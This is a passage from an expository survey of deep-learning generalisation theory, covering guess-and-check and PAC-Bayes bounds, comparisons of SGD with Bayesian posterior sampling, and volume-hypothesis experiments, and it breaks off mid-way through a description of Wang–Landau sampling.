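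Suppose that someone writes down N functions before seeing any data, and that one of them is the target, the function that produces the labels. The learner receives m training examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and picks any function on the list that fits them all. The danger is that a bad function, one with a true risk above ε, fits by luck. Such a function gets a single random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability less than

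(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

There are fewer than N bad functions on the list, so the chance that any of them fits is at most N e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. If ε is 10%, doubling the list costs about seven more examples.

A network's weights have only finitely many settings on a computer, so the list could include them all. A million weights of 8 bits each have 256^1,000,000 settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. The formula then requires 55 million examples to guarantee an error below 10%, about a thousand times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. This is the capacity problem again, because every setting on the list counts equally.

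### Guess-and-check chooses from a shorter list

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guess-and-check needs far less data than this. Let p be the probability that a single random draw of the weights computes the target. Suppose the sequence of random networks is drawn before the training data arrive. Guess-and-check goes through the sequence and stops at the first network that fits the data. The target fits every possible training set, so the search stops no later than the first network that computes the target, which takes about 1/p draws on average to reach. The learner is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions, all fixed before the data arrived. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* calls this list the effective hypothesis class.

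The proof needs some slack, since the target may turn up late. The chance that it is missing from the first τ networks is (1 − p)^τ, which falls below δ/2 once τ reaches about ln(2/δ)/p. Using τ as the length of the list and simplifying, Buzaglo and colleagues found that

m ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for the sampled network to have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (They assume that p is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5.) The number of weights now matters only through its effect on p.

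If p is 2^(−1000), for example, guess-and-check takes about 10^301 attempts, which no computer could make. Yet about 7,100 examples are enough to bring the error below 10% with 99% confidence. The computing time grows with 1/p, but the data needed grow only with the logarithm of 1/p.

The same reasoning turns the volume hypothesis into a theorem for targets with a large enough p. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that, for nearly every training set, the share of fitting weight settings with an error above ε is less than

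2 exp(−(εm − ln(1/p))/6).

With p = 2^(−1000) and 20,000 examples, less than one part in 10^94 of the volume of fitting weights has an error above 10%.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

In practice p is unknown because the target is unknown. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces p with P(S), the probability that random weights fit the training set, which one can estimate from the training data alone. The target is one of the functions that fit, so P(S) is at least as large as p.

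The general theorem takes a prior P, fixed before the data arrive, and any other distribution Q over functions, which may depend on the data. It limits the average error of functions drawn from Q in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q. This is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions drawn from Q, and it measures how far Q has moved away from the prior. For guess-and-check, Q is the posterior, and Q(f) = P(f)/P(S) for every function that fits. The divergence is then exactly ln(1/P(S)). Valle Pérez and colleagues use the theorem in this form:

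−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Here ε is the true risk averaged over functions drawn from the posterior, m is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. The table gives two examples, both with binary labels, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Training labels | P(S) | ln(1/P(S)) | Right-hand side | Limit on average error |
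|---|---|---|---|---|
| structured | 2^(−1000) | 693 | 0.0706 | 6.8% |
| random | 2^(−10,000) | 6,931 | 0.6945 | 50.1% |

The bound's value for random labels follows from counting the possible labellings. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 images with two classes, and the prior probabilities of all these labellings add up to 1, so a labelling chosen at random will rarely have a probability much above 2^(−10,000). The bound is then the error rate of a coin toss, as it should be, because no method can predict random labels. Unlike a bound based only on capacity, this one can differ between real and random labels.

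P(S) is also a product of m factors, one for each training example. Each factor is the probability that a function sampled from those that fit the earlier examples also labels the next one correctly. Apart from small terms, the bound guarantees an accuracy equal to the geometric mean of these factors, which is 93% in the first row of the table. The early factors are based on very few examples and pull the mean down. This is one reason the bound tends to overstate the error at the end of training.

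Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on three image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used 10,000 training images from each and merged the ten classes into two. They could not measure a probability as small as 2^(−1000) by sampling, so they estimated P(S) from a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide.

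| Images | Network | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

When the researchers replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, both the measured error and the bound rose on all three datasets, while the estimate of P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. The bound also ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty.

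The bound is much weaker as a guarantee. It is nearly six times the measured error for the convolutional network on MNIST, and for CIFAR-10 it is 48.5%, about the error rate of a coin toss. The network trained on CIFAR-10 got about two thirds of new images right. A bound of 48.5% corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 2^(−9,500). That is about 2^500 times the 2^(−10,000) typical of random labels, but the bound depends on ln(1/P(S)), which is only about 5% lower. The approximation also seemed to overestimate probabilities, and if so, the correct bounds would be even higher. The bound is better evidence that P(S) tracks the difficulty of a task than that P(S) explains the size of the error.

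### Targets that a small network can compute

The guess-and-check guarantee is useful only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that p is large enough when a narrow "teacher" network computes exactly the target that a wide "student" network has to learn. They restrict each weight to q possible values, including zero, and draw all the weights uniformly.

Take networks with d inputs, one hidden layer and no bias terms, where the teacher has w hidden units and the student has W. The student computes the same function as the teacher if w of its hidden units copy the teacher's weights and the other W − w units have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those silenced units can then take any value. This fixes dw + W of the student's weights, and therefore

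p ≥ q^(−(dw + W)).

Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 10 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight can take 16 values. The student then has 101,000 weights, but only 2,000 of them have to take particular values. About 56,000 examples are enough for an error below 10%, compared with 2.8 million if one counts every setting of the student's weights. Doubling the student's width roughly doubles its weights, but the number that must take particular values rises only from 2,000 to 3,000.

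Surplus units increase the data needed more in deeper networks, because each unit that copies the teacher must have zero weights on its inputs from all the surplus units in the layer below. The amount of data needed is therefore roughly the geometric mean of the amounts that the teacher's size and the student's size would require. If every unit has an adjustable scaling factor, as in some common designs, setting that one factor to zero switches the unit off, so extra width adds much less to the data needed. Convolutional networks behave similarly.

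This argument depends on redundancy, because random sampling would achieve little without it. Buzaglo and colleagues compare two ways of choosing a program at random. In one, all programs have the same length, but the computer ignores everything after an end marker. A short program leaves many bits free, so random bits produce it often. In the other, the sampler chooses uniformly among programs with no surplus bits. Here simple functions lose their advantage, and guess-and-check needs as much data as the size of the whole class would suggest.

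It is unclear whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that, for the bound to match the performance of two standard image networks on ImageNet, teachers would need to exist with about 241,000 weights for ResNet18 and 159,000 for ResNet50. They point out that ordinary training may be unable to find such small networks even if they exist. The main theorem also requires the teacher to make no errors, which no known network achieves even on MNIST. They prove a version for imperfect teachers, but the amount of data it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

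Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, reached a similar result for logical formulas. The learner builds large random trees of AND and OR gates, whose leaves are input variables or their negations, until one fits the data. If the smallest tree for the target has L gates and there are n variables, a random tree computes the target with probability at least on the order of (8n)^(−L). The amount of data needed therefore grows with L log n and does not depend on the size of the random trees. For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels, Berchenko estimates that the method can handle targets on the order of 350,000 gates. This estimate leaves out a constant that depends on the accuracy required. For 90% accuracy, the inequality in the proof allows about 12,000 gates, which is still a large formula.

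In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) consider networks with real-valued outputs that fit the training data exactly. Each example then imposes an equation on the weights, which normally removes one dimension from the set of weight settings that fit. If the network has D weights and the settings that reproduce the target form a set of dimension D*, then after D − D* + 1 examples a random setting that fits the data has exactly zero error on unseen data, with probability 1. For the student and teacher above, with real-valued weights and outputs, that means at most 2,001 examples. The theorem's assumptions are strict. The labels must be free of noise, some setting of the weights must reproduce the target perfectly, and the activation function must be analytic, which excludes ReLU. An exact real number also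 carries unlimited information, unlike a class label.

The narrow-teacher bound still grows with the student's width, so it gives no guarantee for an infinitely wide network. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, removed this limitation for networks whose output is an average over the last hidden layer, scaled so that the hidden units still adapt to the data. For a fixed depth and binary inputs, they proved that an infinitely wide network can learn a target from a polynomial number of examples if and only if some network of polynomial width computes it almost perfectly. ("Polynomial" refers to growth with the number of input bits.) In this setting p shrinks exponentially with width, so the argument from a list of 1/p functions fails. They instead select a limited number of hidden units and show that the smaller network gives nearly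 the same output on every input. The results above did not include the "only if" half, which means that this kind of learner cannot learn a target from a polynomial number of examples if no network of polynomial width computes it almost perfectly.

### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A low bound therefore does not guarantee low error on kinds of input that were absent from training. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though not one that the puzzle of generalisation casts doubt on.

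The guarantees also need a prior that suits the target, but the theorems don't require it to favour simplicity. If random weights mostly computed some family of complicated functions, the same proofs would guarantee good generalisation on targets from that family. Simplicity enters the argument only through the experiments on what random networks compute. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly point out that PAC-Bayes bounds based on compression are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the prior. For any particular training set, however, one can check whether the prior suited the data by estimating P(S).

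Finally, the theorems concern weights drawn from the posterior, whereas in practice people use SGD. The general PAC-Bayes theorem shows what the difference costs, because it holds for any distribution Q, including the SGD distribution. If SGD always ends at a function that fits the data, then

KL(P_SGD ‖ P) = ln(1/P(S)) + KL(P_SGD ‖ P_B),

where KL(Q ‖ P) is the divergence from P to Q. The guarantee therefore carries over to SGD with an extra term that measures how far SGD departs from guess-and-check. SGD does not have to match the posterior closely for this term to be harmless. In the example with 10,000 structured labels, a divergence of 100 raises the limit on the error only from 6.8% to 7.7%, even though it means that the functions SGD finds are typically about e^100 times as probable under SGD as under guess-and-check. In the three-input threshold unit, the divergence is only about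 0.23, compared with 1.39 for ln(1/P(S)). For a large network it is much harder to estimate, and agreement on the most probable functions would not be enough to show that it is small. SGD might still spend some of its runs on functions that guess-and-check would almost never find, and those runs could add a great deal to the divergence.

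## Does SGD find each function as often as random sampling would?

Comparing the SGD distribution P_SGD(f|S) with the posterior P_B(f|S) requires estimating both. Estimating the SGD distribution is simple but slow. One trains the same network many times from fresh random weights and counts how often each function comes out. Guess-and-check would give the posterior, but it would never finish on a network that classifies images. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues made a small comparison on seven-bit functions, using a formula instead of guess-and-check for the posterior, and found the two sets of probabilities close. Mingard and colleagues then made the comparison on images in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, the experiment on which this part of the account is based.

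### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times with SGD to tell even from odd digits in MNIST. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned from 10,000 images. They stopped each run after the first epoch (pass through the data) without training errors, then recorded the network's labels for the same 100 test images. Each list of 100 labels counts as one function, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

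A few tens of the functions SGD found accounted for 90% of its runs. The same few tens came up most often in a million draws from an estimate of the posterior. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The two methods' probabilities for a given function were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

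A factor of ten is a small difference when the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Only about one function in 10²⁵ makes three errors or fewer on the test images, yet both methods almost always find one of these functions.

The agreement over the 913 functions is largely agreement about how hard each of a few digits is, so the functions are not 913 separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that, for both methods, errors on different images are almost independent, so the probability of getting a particular set of images wrong is close to the product of the probabilities for the individual images. Both methods nearly always classify most images correctly, and a few hard images produce most of the errors. The agreement is still a real finding, but a less surprising one, since quite different learning methods would probably misclassify some of the same digits.

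### An infinitely wide network in place of guess-and-check

The estimate of the posterior relies on the fact that a very wide untrained network is approximately a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs on any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of contributions from the hidden units, each multiplied by its own random weight. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of units grows, and the same holds jointly for the outputs on several inputs. The kernel K(x, x′), which is the covariance between the outputs on x and x′ over random draws of the weights, then describes the whole prior. For deeper networks one computes the kernel layer by layer.

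Its great convenience is that conditioning on data takes a formula instead of a search. Code the training labels as −1 and +1 and collect them in a vector y. The outputs on the test images then follow a Gaussian with mean

K_* (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where K holds the kernel values between pairs of training images, K_* those between test and training images, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is a small allowance for error. A similar formula gives the covariance. Drawing outputs from this Gaussian and keeping only their signs yields one function.

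The formula is stricter than guess-and-check, which accepts any weights that put the training outputs on the correct side of zero. With σ² = 0.002, the outputs have to be within about 0.045 of −1 or +1. This suits training with squared error, which has the same targets. For cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classifiers, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation, expectation propagation, which tends to make probabilities too small, so they multiplied its estimates by a constant. The constant was 3.59 for the main MNIST network but about 115,000 for a network trained on film reviews, so for that network only the relative probabilities mean much.

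They checked the substitution on the seven-bit network from the earlier experiments, where real guess-and-check is feasible. They drew 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights and kept those that fitted 32 of the 128 inputs. For every target they tried, the resulting probabilities correlated with SGD's and were similar in size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most probable functions about twice as often as guess-and-check did. The targets had to be fairly simple, because hardly any random setting would have fitted a complex one.

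### Other data, networks and labels

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with other architectures and with Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, four variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each weight. The correlation held in every case, though its strength varied. On Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network with max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) produced the same function in over 99% of both SGD runs and posterior draws. Adding max-pooling raised the probability of the best function under both Adam and the posterior, as one would expect if architecture acts mainly through the prior.

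The table shows four cases trained with squared error. "Shared" functions are those that both methods found.

| Task and optimiser | Test examples | Shared functions' part of the posterior | Shared functions' part of the training runs | Error, posterior | Error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 100 | 99.96% | 97.70% | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 50 | 54.1% | 77.0% | 5.04% | 5.22% |
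| Radar signals, Adam | 50 | 43.1% | 99.8% | 5.41% | 4.59% |
| MNIST with 20% random labels, SGD | 50 | 99.3% | 24.3% | 5.80% | 13.4% |

The film-review figures come from only 2,200 training runs, so the small sample may explain much of the missing overlap. It can't explain the result in the last row, where a fifth of the training labels were randomised. SGD still found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions that no posterior draw produced, and it made more than twice as many errors.

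Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias. With clean labels, a few functions have so much more volume than the rest that the details of the search hardly matter. Random labels flatten the posterior, which makes those details matter. The same reasoning fits their results for smaller training sets. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, the functions found by sampling the posterior accounted for only about 40% of Adagrad's runs. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* likewise found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the data grow.

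These overlaps also give a lower bound on the divergence KL(P_SGD ‖ P_B), the extra term in the PAC-Bayes guarantee for SGD. Sorting functions into shared and unshared gives a bound on the test images of about 0.07 with clean labels and 3.2 with partly random ones. A divergence of either size would barely weaken the guarantee. But the counts give no upper bound, because a function that never appeared in a million posterior draws might have a probability of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵⁰, and the divergence depends heavily on which.

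### Same posterior, different optimisers

The posterior depends on the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the data, but not on the optimiser, the batch size or the learning rate. Any effect these three have on the results is therefore a departure from the sampling claim, and all three had effects. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, Adam's average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. With batches of 128, RMSprop averaged 1.02% and Adagrad 2.63%. Raising the learning rate fourfold removed much of the extra error from large batches. With squared-error loss, the effect of batch size was reversed.

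Mingard and colleagues call these departures second-order effects. That seems fair if the question is why networks generalise at all, since guessing would give an error of 50% and every optimiser's error was below 3%. The departures matter more for predicting which function a training run will produce, and they can be larger on other problems. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on artificial clusters of points. Plain gradient descent separated the classes with a straight boundary, whereas Adam found a curved one closer to the best possible, so no single posterior could closely match both.

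### What the counts could not show

Stopping at the first epoch without errors leaves SGD just inside the region of weights that fit. In the three-input threshold unit, stopping at the edge is why SGD and guess-and-check disagreed. Here Mingard and colleagues tested the effect by training for 64 more epochs. Adam's error fell from 2.20% to about 1.7%, and the probabilities moved closer to the posterior. Early stopping therefore seems to have caused some of the disagreement, and it did not cause the agreement.

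The small test set is a harder limitation to overcome, because doubling its size roughly squares the number of runs needed. Two networks that agree on 100 digits may differ on the next thousand. All the tasks also had only two classes. A million runs are too few to measure how often SGD finds functions that appear less than once in a million runs. The researchers used expectation propagation to estimate that a function's posterior probability falls roughly exponentially with its number of test errors, up to functions that get every test example wrong. They conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way.

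The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, whose hidden layers keep the features that the random weights gave them, whereas an ordinary network can adapt its features to the data. So when SGD and the Gaussian process disagree, we cannot tell which has departed from the network's true posterior. Mingard and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who sampled the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo methods and found larger differences from SGD. *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks* (2024) found that infinite-width predictions rivalled carefully tuned Adam on image data, but that the two no longer matched on an artificial task with 12 input numbers and many more than 12 training examples. The paper compared errors, which is a weaker test than comparing the functions themselves.

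### Why the two might agree

It seems odd that SGD, which follows slopes, should find functions roughly in proportion to their volume in parameter space. Mingard and colleagues argue heuristically that if the volumes of different functions vary over many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes probably also have larger basins of attraction, because a search would need a very strong contrary bias to reverse such differences. They compare this to evolution, where random mutation and selection tend to reach the RNA shapes that the most sequences produce, because a search encounters those first. An advantage of this explanation is that it does not require the search to settle into a long-run equilibrium.

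One case where gradient descent matches random sampling exactly is linear regression with more weights than examples, starting from Gaussian random weights. Training changes only the combinations of weights that the data constrain and leaves the others at their random starting values, so the final weights follow the posterior. Training likewise left the third weight of the threshold unit at its random starting value.

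The neural tangent kernel extends the linear picture to networks. When a network is extremely wide and the learning rate tiny, each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Training then behaves like regression with the kernel

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where the gradients are taken with respect to the starting weights. The match with the posterior is no longer exact, because K governs the random starting function and Θ governs how training changes it.

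Mingard and colleagues drew ten million functions from this idealised version of gradient descent on the MNIST task. These functions accounted for 77.5% of the posterior's probability but only 65.8% of SGD's. The idealised version missed many functions that SGD and random sampling both found fairly often. The researchers suspected that the infinitesimal learning rate was the cause, but had no firm explanation. The result is a problem for deriving the sampling claim from the tangent kernel, because a theory of gradient descent matched SGD less closely than random sampling did.

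### Sampling weights is a different claim

An older line of work also describes SGD as a Bayesian sampler, but it concerns the weights that a single long run passes through. It starts from Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step:

dθ = −∇C(θ) dt + √(2T) dW.

Here C is the loss summed over the training examples plus a penalty on large weights, dW is a small Gaussian noise term that is equally strong in every direction, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. After enough time, the probability density of θ is proportional to e^(−C(θ)/T). For the usual losses and T = 1, this density is the posterior over weights.

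SGD gets noise for free from its random batches. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived its scale as

g ≈ ηN/B,

for learning rate η, N training examples and batches of B. If batch noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points, SGD would be Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to g. It would then end up in each valley of the loss in proportion to that valley's share of the corresponding posterior. Batch noise has neither property, as Smith and Le note. Their experiments on 1,000 MNIST images did confirm a prediction of the noise formula, that the best batch size grows in proportion to the learning rate. This is good evidence that g affects test accuracy, but it doesn't show that the weights follow the posterior.

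Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, obtained an explicit distribution by assuming Gaussian noise of constant covariance, small steps, and a loss shaped like a quadratic bowl around one minimum. SGD with a constant learning rate then settles into a Gaussian cloud around the minimum. For a single weight the cloud has variance

ηc / (2Ba),

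where a is the curvature of the bowl and c the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. Mandt and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size so that the cloud resembled the posterior as closely as possible. That is a recipe for turning SGD into an approximate sampler, and it implies nothing about training with settings chosen for other reasons.

Neural networks break these assumptions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives uneven, changing noise and the many flat directions of the loss as reasons why SGD departs from Bayesian inference. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how the weights can keep circulating after the loss has levelled off, which they would not do in equilibrium. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) has the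 most extreme case, in which SGD's long-run distribution collapses onto a line in weight space, so its divergence from the posterior over weights is infinite.

Many rescaled versions of a ReLU network compute the same function, so SGD and the posterior can give every function the same probability even when the divergence between their distributions over weights is infinite. This could happen if SGD always ended with the weights into and out of each hidden unit in balance, while the posterior was spread over every rescaled version. Conversely, a run that sampled perfectly around one minimum would not show how often separate runs reach that minimum. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs long before any long-run distribution could have formed, so theorems about such distributions neither explain nor refute their result.

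### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that the strong claim, that training samples from the posterior over weights, is likely false for real networks. Even Langevin dynamics, for which the claim holds in principle, would need unrealistically long runs to sample from that posterior. For the same reason, *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that researchers should test samplers only near a trained solution.

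In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) offer a theory of how SGD and the posterior differ. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions of good weights are easier to reach than others. Under their assumptions, SGD's local long-run distribution is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power. The power depends on the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of nearly-as-good weights around a solution shrinks as one tightens the tolerance on loss.

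To test their theory, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network on the "moons" data, two interlocking crescents of points, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than Langevin sampling did. After correction for tempering, the divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009. However, they chose the length scale in the correction by looking at how well the theory agreed with SGD, so the match is partly due to fitting. They present the theory as an explanation of the earlier results on functions, but it assumes an approximate steady state, and runs that stop at the first error-free epoch have not had time to reach one.

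*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out one way that training without noise can give a different result from the posterior. Running Langevin dynamics to equilibrium and then shrinking the noise to zero gives a limit of the posterior. Removing the noise first leaves gradient descent in very small steps, which may settle somewhere else because it can get trapped in a part of weight space that Langevin dynamics would eventually escape at any positive temperature.

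On more practical tasks, researchers now usually start their samplers from networks that an optimiser has already trained. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) did this on 30 tabular data sets. Further sampling changed a standard score for probabilistic predictions by between −1.12% and +0.42% on average, depending on the sampler, the network and the amount of data. The trained networks therefore predicted about as well as the posterior samples near them. But a sampler that starts where the optimiser stopped cannot measure how often guess-and-check would have found the same functions.

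## Do randomly sampled networks generalise as well as trained ones?

The comparison on handwritten digits used an infinitely wide network in place of guess-and-check. Other researchers have sampled the weights of ordinary finite networks and tested whether these networks do as well on new data as trained ones. If SGD finds each function about as often as guess-and-check does, the two should have about the same average error. A large difference would count against this claim, but equal errors would not prove it, because two equally accurate methods can make different mistakes.

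These experiments test the volume hypothesis, the claim that weights that generalise well take up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses the same name for the claim that gradient descent reaches a given test loss about as often as randomly chosen weights would, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* uses it for a claim about the neighbourhoods of trained solutions. Both of those claims are about where training ends, whereas the one tested here is only about the weights that fit the training data.

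### From many optimisers to none

The idea grew out of the observation that the choice of optimiser matters less than expected. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained the image classifier VGG13 with eleven gradient methods and two methods that use no gradients. All thirteen trained networks generalised far better than a linear model. The researchers inferred that much of the bias towards networks that generalise comes from the geometry of the loss function, which all the optimisers shared.

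In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced the optimiser with guess-and-check, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fit the training images. The network was a LeNet, a small convolutional design, with more than 10,000 weights, and the training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Although some weight settings for this network fit the training images and get 10,000 test examples wrong, guess-and-check did much better than a linear model and, in the researchers' comparison, about as well as SGD. They concluded that volume alone lets networks generalise when data are scarce.

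However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses. They acknowledge in their slides on the work that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses. If a low loss goes with good generalisation, and SGD regularly reaches losses that random draws seldom reach, then SGD has a real advantage that this comparison excludes.

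For larger training sets and more classes, where guessing would take too long, the researchers used two other methods without gradients. One changed a single weight at a time, and the other searched at random near the best solution so far. Networks found by either method generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. This is good evidence that networks can generalise without gradients. However, the researchers accept that the result does not directly support a claim about volume, because both methods improve a solution step by step.

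### Sixteen images of zeros and sevens

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the apparent tie between guess-and-check and SGD to SGD's initial weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Guess-and-check depends only on the predicted class, so the scale of the weights does not affect it. SGD, however, follows the slope of the loss. When the weights start between −1 and 1, the outputs are so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as every training example is classified correctly. The slope is then nearly zero too, so SGD in effect stops just inside the region of weights that fit the training data.

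The usual remedy is Kaiming initialisation, which makes the random starting weights smaller when a unit has more inputs. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks for each method, the average test accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from a suitable starting scale | 96.3% |

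Guess-and-check made more than four times as many errors as properly started SGD. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them, and they ended up no different from networks trained in the normal way. So only a small fraction of the weights that fit the data can generalise as well as SGD's, at least with so little data.

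Peleg and Hein also objected to the way the earlier work had measured loss. Since anyone can shrink the loss of a ReLU network that fits the data by scaling up its weights, a fair comparison has to cancel the scale. Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two outputs on the input x. Chiang and colleagues divided it by the size of the weights,

γ(x) = g(x) / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ … ‖W_L‖),

where ‖W_l‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer l. Peleg and Hein divided it by the steepest slope of g with respect to the input, which they estimated from the training and test images:

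ρ(x) = g(x) / max_z ‖∇g(z)‖.

This quantity has a geometric meaning. If g changes by at most s per unit of distance, then x lies at least |g(x)|/s away from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The product of weight sizes also gives an upper limit on the slope, but it is a loose limit, and how loose depends on the network's width. Among guess-and-check networks with similar losses, wider ones did better when Peleg and Hein calculated the loss from γ and worse when they calculated it from ρ. The average over all the networks that fit needs no normalisation, and it hardly changed with width.

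With 16 images, guess-and-check still scored about 33 points above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 46 points for SGD. The experiment therefore supports the view that the architecture contributes a lot to generalisation, and contradicts only the stronger claim that SGD adds little to it.

### Estimating volumes without guessing

A function chosen uniformly at random fits 32 two-class examples about once in four billion attempts. For 600 examples and ten classes, the rate is once in 10^600. Random networks fit more often than random functions when the labels follow a simple rule, but guessing still soon becomes impractical as examples are added. Physicists face the same problem with rare arrangements of atoms, and they have methods for measuring how many arrangements there are at each energy without having to find the rare ones by chance.

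Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports an early measurement of it in a small network that learned to separate the arms of a spiral. Among the weights with no training errors, those in the largest part of the volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with the network's depth.

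Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied methods from molecular simulation to four tasks to find which test performance occupied the most volume in weight space at a given low training loss. This performance was generally equal to or better than that of networks trained by SGD. For a network with 362 weights and 250 MNIST images, it was about 76% accuracy, against 68% for SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

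The same approach, applied to grokking, shows random sampling beating training by more than in the four earlier tasks. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it begins to do well on new data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* attributes this delay to gradient methods "cooling" the weights too fast, which traps them in solutions that do not generalise, just as a liquid cooled too fast turns into glass because it has no time to crystallise. Departing from the posterior therefore does not always help SGD generalise.

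### How Wang–Landau sampling counts networks

These results seemed to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference, and in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* they measured volumes with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. Their networks had binary weights, each +1 or −1, so the volume of a region was the number of weight settings in it. The base network had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs. Its 75,958 weights had 2^75,958 possible settings.

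For each training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they wanted the number of settings g(A, Q) that have both. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates these numbers, up to a common factor, with a random walk that corrects itself as it goes:

1. Set every estimate g(A, Q) to 1, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine here), and work out the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
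3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by f, and add one to a tally of visits to that pair.
5. When the tallies are nearly equal, reset them, replace f with its square root, and continue.

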